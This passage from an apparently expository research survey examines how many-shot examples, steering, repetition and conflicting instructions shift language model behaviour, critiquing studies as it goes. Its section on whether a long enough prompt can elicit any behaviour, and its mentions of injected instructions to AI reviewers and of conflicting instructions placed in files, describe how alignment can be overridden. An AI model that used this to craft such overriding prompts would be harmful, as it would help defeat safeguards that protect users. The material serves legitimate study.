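| With the number of examples | 18th | 35th |
| With its square root | 291st | 1,161st |

Under square-root growth, the same thousandfold cut in the prior raises the number of examples needed by 870 instead of 17, because doubling the evidence required quadruples the number of examples. The cut still doesn't rule the behaviour out. At 50 tokens each, the 1,161 examples now needed come to about 58,000 tokens, well within a current context window. The square root is only an illustration, and Bigelow and colleagues fit α separately for each model and behaviour.

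Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each example gave the answer of a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The persona's answer was yes for half the questions in each set and no for the other half, so a model couldn't adopt the persona just by repeating one answer. For each number of examples, up to 128, the researchers averaged the results over 100 random selections.

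In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and then levelling off. This shape follows from the formula, because a steady rise in log-odds changes a probability near 50% much more than one close to 0 or 1. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but took up a persona after only a few examples.

### Steering shifts the curve

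Bigelow and colleagues combined the examples with activation steering, the technique that Farahani and colleagues used to push models towards copying or recall. They obtained a direction in the same way, by comparing answers that matched the persona with answers that didn't, and added a multiple m of it while the model read the prompt. In their formula, this adds a constant amount, a·m, to the log-odds:

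log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Steering acts like a change of prior. It moves the S-curve sideways, so the model needs fewer examples to adopt the persona, or more if m is negative. In the worked example, steering that removed half the initial deficit of 6.9 nats would make the persona more probable than the alternative at the 9th example instead of the 18th. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, this would happen at the 73rd example instead of the 291st.

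Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour takes over:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The formula's estimates of this point correlated with the measured values at 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions of the probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measurements at 0.98 on average. That is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but correlation is a lenient test when many of the values are near their maximum. Because Bigelow and colleagues left out steering strengths rather than long prompts, they tested how well the formula predicts the effect of a new steering strength more than how well it predicts the effect of a hundred examples from the effect of five.

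When Bigelow and colleagues steered the models too strongly, the models' answers moved towards chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. They also fitted their curves to averages, so a single prompt may not produce a smooth curve.

Ordinary text is less regular than a list of examples. In a follow-up, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model a story one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence how happy or sad the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them. The S-curve suits prompts in which every example supports the same task, but no simple function of length can describe how these ratings change, because the amount of evidence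 in a sentence depends on its content.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of up to four tasks in random order, with twenty of each, and measured the probability of each task's correct answer to a new question. In one prompt, the examples were sums with answers in numerals, English, French or Spanish. Asked for 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11 to the four versions of the right answer, compared with 0.25 each for an equal split.

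Llama-3 70B leaned towards numerals and Qwen-1.5 72B towards English words, while GPT-3.5 had no strong preference. When the examples variously paired country names with the capital, the continent or the name in uppercase, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital. In a set of tasks about the first and last letters of words, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter. Xiong and colleagues regard some tasks as harder than others, so a low probability may mean either that the model gave the task little weight or that it identified the task but failed to work out the answer.

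These results fit an average over tasks, but they don't fit the simplest Bayesian learner, which assumes that one task produced the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 60 examples of one task and 40 of another, each favouring its own task by 1.5 to 1, and the priors are equal. The 40 examples of the second task cancel out 40 of the first, and the remaining 20 give odds of about 3,300 to 1 for the first task, so this learner would be almost certain of it rather than 60% confident.

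Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each showed only one task, such as returning the second of eight characters. When a test prompt mixed two tasks, the probability the model gave to each task's answer roughly matched that task's share of the examples, with about half for each when the examples were evenly split. A learner would do this if it assumed that each example could have its own task and estimated how common each task was.

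The two kinds of learner would treat exceptions differently. Suppose five of the twenty lines in the French prompt had proper French translations and the other fifteen had copies. For the one-task learner, the five translations would in effect cancel five of the copies, leaving a net ten examples of copying. The learner that follows the mixture would keep about a quarter of its probability on French.

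Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer network of the kind used for language models could share probability in this way. The network would compare each example with the output each task would have produced, mark the tasks that match, and average the marks across the examples. Averaging gives each task a share of probability proportional to the number of examples that match it, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from each example. The proof does not show that training produces such a network.

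The researchers found signs of blending inside Llama-3 8B. Earlier work had shown that a model's internal activity contains a task vector, a pattern that represents the task it has inferred. With a mixed prompt, this vector lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the mixture. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model spread its probability over both answers. However, this produced more irrelevant output than a real mixed prompt, so blending can't be the full explanation.

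Larger models tended to match the mix of tasks in the prompt more closely. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters prompts that combined six operations on a number, such as doubling it or adding one. The two largest models came closest to the proportions in the prompt. Whatever the proportions, a model usually continues with a single task once it has produced the first token of its answer.

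### Can a long enough prompt elicit any behaviour?

If examples can overcome any prior, no behaviour that a model might show is safely out of reach. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

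P(text) = w·P_bad(text) + (1 − w)·P_good(text)

The weight w is the prior of the bad source. The theorem needs two conditions. Text from the bad source must favour that source over the good one by more than d nats per sentence on average, however long the text already is. And the average score of what the bad source writes next must be no higher than some negative level g, whatever comes before it. Then, for any margin ε, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below g + ε, and its length in sentences is:

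length = [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d

This has the same structure as the worked example. With a w of 0.001, a d of ln 1.5 and a margin of 0.1, the prompt needs about 26 sentences. With a w of one in a million, it needs about 43, again 17 more. Having the model write n responses and keeping the best-behaved one also lengthens the required prompt by only (ln n)/d, or about 11 sentences for a hundred responses.

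The theorem shows that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour to which the model gives some probability, but only under demanding conditions that summaries of the result often omit. The second condition requires a bad source to stay bad whatever text precedes it. A model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, but the possibility of a rare bad sentence does not show that such a source exists. For example, a character in a novel who insults people may apologize after a scene that calls for it, and a bad source that behaves this way does not meet the condition.

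The theorem's requirement that evidence accumulate steadily is also doubtful. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, each further example added less evidence than the last. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the evidence from each example fades as a power law, though the formula for the prompt length changes. If the total evidence keeps growing, as it does with square-root growth, a suitable prompt still exists, but it may be too long for the context window. If the total levels off before it overcomes the prior, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate filter that checks the model's output.

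Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy of it to be disagreeable and used that instead. The evidence came to about 20 nats per sentence, enough to multiply the odds by almost 500 million. As both models read more text that favoured the bad behaviour, the original's predictions converged on the copy's within about three sentences. A preface that encouraged good behaviour delayed the convergence by about one sentence.

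The experiment shows that a small amount of text could drastically change this model's behaviour, at roughly the rate the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence for the theory's description of the model, because the disagreeable copy came from extra training and may not resemble anything inside the original. The chat model also dates from 2023. The theorem is not specific to any model, but its conditions have to be checked for each one.

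### When more examples make answers worse

Accuracy sometimes falls as examples accumulate, although in the formula of Arora and colleagues the probability of the next example can only rise or level off. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave increasing numbers of worked mathematics problems to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose, peaked and then declined in all of them. In two Qwen2.5 models built for very long contexts, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though less so in the larger one.

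Similar declines occur with fewer examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that a model given 400 examples on two sets of mathematics problems, or 250 on hard science questions, did worse than with a handful. This was partly because it more often answered in the wrong format. A Bayesian account has difficulty explaining this, because the format is presumably what the examples most clearly have in common.

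Accuracy may fall as examples accumulate partly because the prompt gets longer. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), researchers lengthened a good prompt either by repeating its helpful example or by adding examples from unrelated problems. Both methods helped at first but eventually pushed accuracy below what the model achieved with no examples. The content of the examples can also reduce accuracy. On tasks where examples already hurt, replacing random ones with examples retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The researchers attribute the harm to long contexts, which impair reasoning, and to examples that distract the model from the question.

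On other tasks, performance keeps improving as examples are added. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests whether models can infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. Without examples, accuracy is around 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about that share of questions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct went from 19.0% with no examples to 29.1% with 8 and 34.7% with 64. A version of the same model specialized in mathematics rose from 19.6% to 25.3% and then fell back to 20.4%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly improved. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that performance on tasks with long, open-ended answers tended to improve all the way from 4 to 128 examples. On one classification task, however, Qwen2.5-7B went from the best of the models tested to the worst.

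These results make more sense if accuracy depends on both choosing the right task and carrying it out. A model can identify the task from a school mathematics problem alone, so hundreds of examples add little information about the task and can still interfere with solving the problem. When the arithmetic is altered, the model has more to learn from examples. The persona experiments require only a yes or a no, so a model that has identified the persona can keep giving the persona's answers even if a long context makes reasoning harder.

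A model that solves fewer problems after 900 examples may still be performing the same task, but with more errors, so a fall in accuracy doesn't mean that it has gone back to the task it would have performed without the examples. Copying a sentence takes no reasoning, so a model could copy just as reliably with hundreds more lines in the French prompt.

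## Does repeating the same text count as more evidence?

A pasted copy of a statement gives an ideal reasoner no new evidence about whether the statement is true. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The museum closes at six", and this sentence is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the museum closes at six as if it doesn't. Reading it once multiplies the odds that the museum closes at six by 1.5. If someone pasted the same passage in twice, the second copy would have appeared whether or not the sentence was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds. Twenty pasted copies still multiply the odds by only 1.5, while twenty independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply them by about 3,300.

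Real repetition is often somewhere in between. People repeat what they consider important, so a repeated sentence can show what the writer wants even if it adds nothing about museums. The Bayesian formula that Arora and colleagues fitted can't make this distinction because it models all examples as identical. Self-reinforcement doesn't show whether a model treats repetition as evidence that a claim is true, because the model can correctly predict that a string will recur even if the string is false. A better test is to repeat a claim and then ask a question that the claim would answer.

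### The effect of unlimited repetition

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition with prompts that give a question, then a short block asserting one particular answer, repeated word for word, and then a cue for the model's answer. Some answers flipped after very few copies and others only after many. In other cases the model's preference shifted a little and then stopped, or the answer never changed.

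They explain this with a theorem. As the number of copies grows without limit, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed value, and so do the logits computed from it. The log-odds between two answers, which are the difference between their logits, therefore approach a fixed value too. Suppose the original answer starts 4 nats ahead. If repetition can shift the log-odds by at most 3 nats, the answer will never change, but if it eventually shifts them by 5, the answer flips. In the Bayesian formula, by contrast, enough copies overcome any initial lead.

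The proof is about attention. An attention head scores each earlier position, raises e to the power of that score to get a weight, and outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions.

1. Many current models encode position by rotating a token's internal vectors through angles proportional to its place in the text. The score then depends on the distance δ between two positions and is a sum of a fixed number of waves: score(δ) = c + Σ(αᵢ cos ωᵢδ + βᵢ sin ωᵢδ). The score oscillates with distance but can't grow without limit.
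2. In the first layer, every copy of a given token carries the same information, and only its distance differs. Over many copies the oscillations average out, so each token in the block ends up with a stable average weight, and the head's output settles.
3. The question and the cue have a fixed number of tokens with bounded weights. Their combined share of the attention therefore falls to zero as copies accumulate.
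4. A copy late in the sequence has so many copies before it that its state hardly differs from that of the next one. The second layer thus receives an almost perfectly repeating input, and the same argument applies there and in every later layer.

The theorem assumes that the context window is infinite, that rotation is the only source of information about position, and that internal states stay within some bound. Real models have finite windows, so the theorem describes the limit of a trend but doesn't guarantee that a model reaches that limit within its window.

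### Why a bounded effect can still be large

The third step of the proof shows that a bounded effect can still be large. Suppose a question has 30 tokens, a repeated block has 5, and an attention head gives each question token ten times the weight of a block token. With one copy of the block, the question receives 98% of the attention that the two share. With 60 copies it receives half, and with 1,000 it receives less than 6%. As copies are added, the head's output can get very close to what the block alone would supply, but can't go past it.

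The proof by Hu and colleagues implies that if the question's share of attention vanishes in every layer, then in the limit the prediction depends only on the repeated block and the text after it. This is stronger than their own conclusion, which describes the limits as depending on the question. The predictions in their experiments can still depend on the question, partly because the block names a different answer for each question, and partly because 1,000 copies may be far too few to approach the limit. If an attention head scores the question's tokens 10 nats above the block's, each question token gets about 22,000 times the weight of a block token, and in the example above the question would keep 99% of the attention after 1,000 copies.

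Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on three main sets of questions. For each layer, they measured how much its contribution to the preference between the two answers was still varying, as a share of the contribution's total shift. At 1,000 copies, this share was at most 10% in 87% to 100% of layers, and at most 1% in 34% to 95% of layers, depending on the model and the questions. Most layers' contributions had roughly settled, but many were still changing slightly.

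Hu and colleagues also estimated the limiting preference and used it to predict whether an answer would change. At 1,000 copies, the predictions were right in 80% to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the change was between two wrong answers, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The estimate uses the model's internal states from a run on the full prompt, including all the copies, which limits how far the predictions count as forecasts. Accuracy counts correct predictions of "no change", while the F1 score, which they also report, ignores them. Comparing the two shows that, for five of the six models, such predictions made up less than a tenth of the cases. The results are therefore weaker evidence that some answers never change than that the method recognizes the ones that do.

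Hu and colleagues conclude that repetition does not act as accumulating evidence, but the theorem alone can't establish this. It assumes that internal states are bounded, which caps the log-odds for any prompt, including one that gives a thousand different arguments for the same answer. An experiment to separate repetition from evidence would have to compare many copies of one argument with equally many distinct arguments, and Hu and colleagues tested only copies.

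### More copies can make a word less likely

A state can overshoot before it converges. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times and found that the effect depended on where the model made its prediction. Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models Wang tested this way. Inside a new sentence, such as one beginning "The word I keep thinking about is", the noun's average probability rose to a peak and was lower by 30 copies in 12 of 13 models.

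The size of the decline varied widely. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability fell from 0.22 at 3 copies to 0.07 at 30. In SmolLM2-360M, it fell only from 0.11 at 20 copies to 0.10 at 30. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, where the probability was still rising at 30 copies. In tests with Spanish, Chinese, German and French, the average turned downward in 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and sentence.

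Wang's preferred statistic makes the pattern look more universal. For each word, it takes the highest probability at any number of copies, subtracts the probability at 30 copies, and divides by the highest. The average across words was above zero in all 13 models and all 42 combinations. But the statistic can't be negative, because the highest probability is never below the probability at 30 copies. A single word that happens to peak early is therefore enough to make the average positive, so the average curves are better evidence.

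The probability declined even in sentences that call for the repeated word, which Wang tried because a writer who has just used one word thirty times might be about to introduce another. With random filler, an unrelated repeated word or nothing in place of the thirty copies, the noun's probability was below 0.001 in all four models tested. Words of related meaning made the noun's synonyms more likely but left the noun itself at 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.04 to 0.26 after thirty exact copies. Exact copies clearly make the noun likely in the new sentence. It is less clear whether they also make it less likely after the peak, because no condition combined a few copies of the noun with enough filler to match the length of thirty.

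A lack of attention doesn't explain the decline either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention on the block grew from about 11% at 3 copies to 47% at 30, while the probability of the noun fell. Attention grew in the same way in two other models that continue text. Wang doesn't propose a mechanism, but the result suggests that measuring the effect of repetition at a single point in a prompt can mislead.

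### Does repetition make a claim seem true?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 human participants with 1,000 simulated by a version of GPT-3. Participants first rated statements for one quality, such as interest, and later rated a set that included some of the same statements. Earlier exposure raised ratings of truth, but not of interest, sentiment or importance, in both people and the model. Truth ratings did not rise if participants had also rated the statements for truth the first time.

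Newer models differ in how they respond to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user reading five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once. With the feeds still in context, they then asked the model to rate the repeated statement and three unseen ones on a scale from 1 to 7. They used 100 statements, each with ten different sets of surrounding posts, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than unseen ones.

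| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

All differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Bouleimen and colleagues attribute a genuine illusory truth effect to Gemma because its truth ratings rose the most. Qwen's ratings rose on every measure, and most for importance, which they interpret as a general effect of familiarity. The two effects are hard to separate, since Gemma also rated repeated statements clearly higher for importance and sentiment. In GPT-3, by contrast, only truth ratings rose.

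In the three models whose truth ratings rose, statements that had scored low when unseen gained more than those that had scored high. Differences between the sets of surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, had no significant effect.

This experiment compares five appearances with none, so it can't show whether the repeats added anything to the first appearance. Even an ideal reasoner might raise its estimate after reading a claim once. The models had also commented on the posts or reshared them, so a model may have been staying consistent with its own reaction to a statement instead of responding to the repetition.

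Repeating an instruction doesn't necessarily make it more effective either. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* and found that repeating an injected instruction did not steadily raise its success.

### Why a second reading helps

Repeating the whole prompt, including the question, doesn't push the model towards any particular answer, and it often makes the answer better. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in early 2025. Sending the prompt twice produced statistically significant improvements in 47 of 70 benchmark comparisons and significant losses in none. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences in 70 comparisons, and some of those would be losses.

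The biggest gains came on tasks designed to show the benefit. In one, the model reads a list of fifty names and must give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got this right 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. A third copy often helped further on such tasks but made little difference on most others. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit doesn't come from length alone.

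Repetition helps because a token in these models can draw information only from tokens before it. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options first and the question last, the model processes the options without any information about the question. When the prompt is repeated, each option in the second copy comes after a full copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing the option. As this explanation predicts, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it.

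Repeating a text adds no evidence, but it lets a language model make fuller use of the evidence it already has. The model does a limited amount of computation at each token, and the second copy gives it more positions to compute at, with better information available at each. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need the second copy, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from the first.

Reasoning before answering provides much of the same benefit as repeating the prompt. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, repetition significantly improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22, which is close to what chance would produce. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt, which already gives them a second copy of those parts.

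The effect also appears in newer models that answer questions about images. In the usual format, the image comes first, so the model processes it without access to the question. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question. The average score over 12 benchmarks rose for all 12 models in their main test. The gains were modest, from 0.1 to 1.7 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 70.9 to 72.6 and Gemini 3 Flash from 84.1 to 85.2. For nine of the models, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero.

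Zhang and colleagues then varied what they repeated in the nine open models. Placing a second copy of the image before the question raised the average by 0.4 points, and placing it after the question raised it by 0.5. Repeating only the question raised the average by 0.3 points, and repeating both raised it by 0.8. The small difference between the two image positions weakly supports the idea that access to the question matters, and one of the three model families showed the reverse. Attention maps are more suggestive. In three examples, placing the second copy after the question shifted its attention towards the relevant part of the first, such as the player whose bib colour the question asked about.

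In another test, Zhang and colleagues stopped the final answer from using the original image and question directly, leaving only the second image and a short cue. This still recovered 81% to 103% of the improvement that the ordinary prompt gave over the cue alone, so the model had evidently stored information about the question at the positions of the second image. In some models a blank image could serve this purpose too, and placing one between two copies of the question improved reasoning scores. Extra positions can help even when they hold no relevant content, although adding full stops didn't help in the text experiments. Unlike with text, the gains were similar whether or not the models reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues say this is because written reasoning adds new text but can't change how the model processed the image.

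### When one token fills the context

A very long run of a single token can make a model fail at a simple task. For example, some models asked to repeat one word eventually drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the context is useful to it. Models learn to put the unneeded weight on the first token, which contributes little to the output, and they need this sink to write fluently.

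To create an attention sink, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama-2-7B, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a recognizable internal state. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this state by adding very large values, which attract attention in later layers.

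A long run of one token accidentally produces the same mark as the first token. When a head averages over hundreds of identical tokens, its output is nearly the same as when a single token attends only to itself. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the state of its last token converges to the state that token would have alone, whatever text came before the run. The earlier text loses its influence in the same way as the question does in the theorem of Hu and colleagues. The neurons then treat each repeated token as if it were the first, so the model forms many sinks instead of one. Disabling these neurons removed the large values from both the first token and the repeated ones, which is causal evidence that the same mechanism produces both.

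The number of copies needed ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some words didn't produce sinks in Llama-2 however often they appeared, and the way the first layer identifies the first token was specific to that model.

Yona and colleagues propose a patch that holds the responsible neuron's activity constant at every position after the first token, using its value at the second token of the prompt, where there is normally no sink. In their examples, patched models kept repeating the word instead of drifting, but Yona and colleagues don't report how often the patch works. Its side effects on five standard benchmarks were small. Scores for two LLaMA models changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points, while Mistral-7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on every benchmark. The patch removes the false sinks, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't fully fix the underlying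 weakness, because a long enough run of copies still crowds out the rest of the prompt.

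## When the examples and the instruction disagree, which does the model follow?

Models sometimes follow the instruction and sometimes follow the examples. In one recent experiment, a single ordinary sentence was enough to override an instruction about what a word meant. In another, one model still followed its instruction after fifty replies that ignored it, while four others failed to follow it at least half the time after one such reply. The outcome depends most on the model, but also on the number, wording and position of the contrary examples, and on what the instruction leaves open.

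### A contest for tasks that larger models fail

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks. In several of them, a repeated pattern conflicts with the task the model should perform.

In Pattern Match Suppression, the prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, and supplies the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The correct sixth symbol is another A, because B would continue the pattern. The researchers checked which of the two symbols the model gave the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Nearly all the larger models scored zero. The exceptions were two versions of GPT-4 and versions of GPT-3 with extra training on outputs that people had rated highly.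 The smallest model in most series scored above zero, perhaps because it was worse at detecting the alternation.

McKenzie and colleagues admit that "unexpectedly" is vague, but people who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time. The wording is therefore clear enough for a human reader.

Repetitive Algebra begins with an instruction to answer simple algebra questions, followed by ten worked examples. The first nine all have the same answer, such as 39, and the tenth has a different one, such as 35. The answer to the final question is 39 again. A model gets this right if it solves the equation or copies the most frequent answer, and wrong if it copies the most recent one. The task can therefore show a bias towards recent text, but it can't show whether a model that answers correctly solved the equation or copied the majority. In the published sample, the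 final question has the same numbers as the ninth example, so a model could also answer correctly by finding that example and copying its answer.

The effect of model size on accuracy in this task varied by model series. Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, which suggests that the larger ones relied more on the last example. In OPT and the versions of GPT-3 with extra training, accuracy mostly rose with size, or fell and then rose. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect.

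A third task, Hindsight Neglect, uses correct examples that also fit a wrong rule. Each example describes a bet and labels the decision to take it as right or wrong. In all ten examples, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so the outcome alone was enough to find the correct answer. In the final question, the outcome and the odds point to different answers. Small models scored near chance, while larger ones in several series followed the outcome and scored below chance.

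### The same tasks on later models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any contest model. As model size increased, accuracy rose steadily on Repetitive Algebra but kept falling on Pattern Match Suppression, where even the best result was far below chance.

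With one worked example of an unexpected ending, accuracy still fell at first as model size increased, but it recovered in the largest model. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, accuracy rose with size throughout. The original failure may therefore have been partly due to uncertainty about what the instruction meant, which an example can resolve. Examples can thus support an instruction as well as compete with it, and here one helped the model avoid following a pattern elsewhere in the prompt.

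In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks. These models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, however long they reasoned. On Pattern Match Suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate as it reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues describe Repetitive Algebra as many problems with one answer followed by similar problems with different answers, but they omit that the frequent answer is the correct one. The high scores on this task are still easy to explain, because a model that can reliably solve one-step equations can answer correctly without copying.

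### Copying an answer instead of working it out

Weaker models copy answers from the examples even when the examples are correct and fit the instruction. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) call this copying bias, and they count a wrong response as a copying error if it matches an answer in the examples. Suppose the task is to count vowels, and the prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1 before asking about "Florida". The right answer is 3, so 1 or 2 would be a copying error, while 4 would be an ordinary error.

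Researchers measured copying errors in three small models, GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, when the models made words lowercase, formed plurals and added "-ing" to verbs. Most of the errors were copies. The measure suits tasks like these, which have many possible answers. In a yes-or-no task whose examples include both answers, every error would count as copying, whatever caused it.

Ali and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible, using only the vowel-counting task.

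1. They collected prompts on which the model made a copying error.
2. For each neuron in a layer, they increased its weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. They added up the effect on the gap between the probability of the right answer and the total probability of the answers in the examples.
3. They averaged this score over the prompts and set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried removing from 1% to 10% of the neurons in each layer and kept whichever choice worked best on further vowel-counting prompts.

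The same cut also raised accuracy on other tasks without further adjustment. The gains were largest when the prompt had only one example. OPT-350M's accuracy at converting letters to uppercase rose from 24% to 51% with one example, but only from 92% to 97% with four. On antonyms, GPT2-Small's accuracy rose from 6% to 19% with one example. Bloom-560M's rose from 57% to 61% with one example and didn't improve with two or three.

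Removing the same share of neurons at random usually had little effect. It did raise GPT2-Small's one-example accuracy on uppercase letters from 24% to 34%, while removing copying neurons raised it to 53%, so some of the larger gain wasn't specific to those neurons. Ali and colleagues report that their method rarely reduced accuracy, and then only marginally. But none of their tasks requires a model to reproduce a long passage, where losing copying neurons would probably do the most harm.

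Later work makes it less likely that a few components cause all copying. In their test with made-up word endings, Yang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that most favoured the copied answer. This made that answer less likely in several models, but the models that had preferred the copied answer still preferred it. No set of five heads accounted for most of the influence of the nearby example.

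Yang and colleagues also changed a model's internal representation of the request to correspond to a different combination of endings. Models that tended to copy switched to the new combination if it was already in the prompt, but rarely if they had to construct it. They had evidently processed the request but generally couldn't produce an answer that wasn't in the prompt.

The examples a model sees in training may also encourage copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning models with examples in the prompt and finds more blind copying after training on examples similar to the question than after training on contrasting ones.

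### Frequent, recent and contradictory examples

Even when a model picks from a fixed set of labels, it may favour some of them for reasons unrelated to the question. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with identifying three such biases in 2021. Majority-label bias favours the most common label among the examples, recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and common-token bias favours words that are common in general. In Repetitive Algebra, majority-label bias and recency bias favour different answers.

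Position also matters when two instructions conflict. In one test, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) places conflicting instructions inside realistic text, such as a user's request, a file or a page of saved notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

Majority-label bias suggests that one faulty example among many good ones should do little damage. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this with two tasks that a model can't do without examples: inferring an arithmetic operation from solved problems and learning the meanings of invented words. The researchers changed one example to follow a different rule and kept the rest correct.

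Changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58, in four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples supported the right rule. On the arithmetic task, when the changed example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

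Both of the Bayesian learners described earlier would still assign the highest probability to the majority rule's answer. The damage also depended on where the odd example appeared, even though every example carried equal evidence.

Jiao and colleagues traced the failure to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers attended disproportionately to certain positions, and their output changed sharply when the example there was wrong. Heads in the late layers then supported the correct answer less. In one analysis, the final layer assigned a probability of 0.39 to the right rule and 0.22 to the odd rule, compared with 0.53 and 0 without the odd example. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, which is causal evidence that they contribute to the errors.

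### How many contrary replies does it take?

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models still follow an instruction as the number of contrary examples grows. The first user message tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation. Next come between 1 and 50 exchanges in which every assistant reply, written by the researchers, goes against the instruction. The researchers then ask a new question and record whether the model follows the instruction. They tested 13 models, with 35 sets of questions for each number of exchanges.

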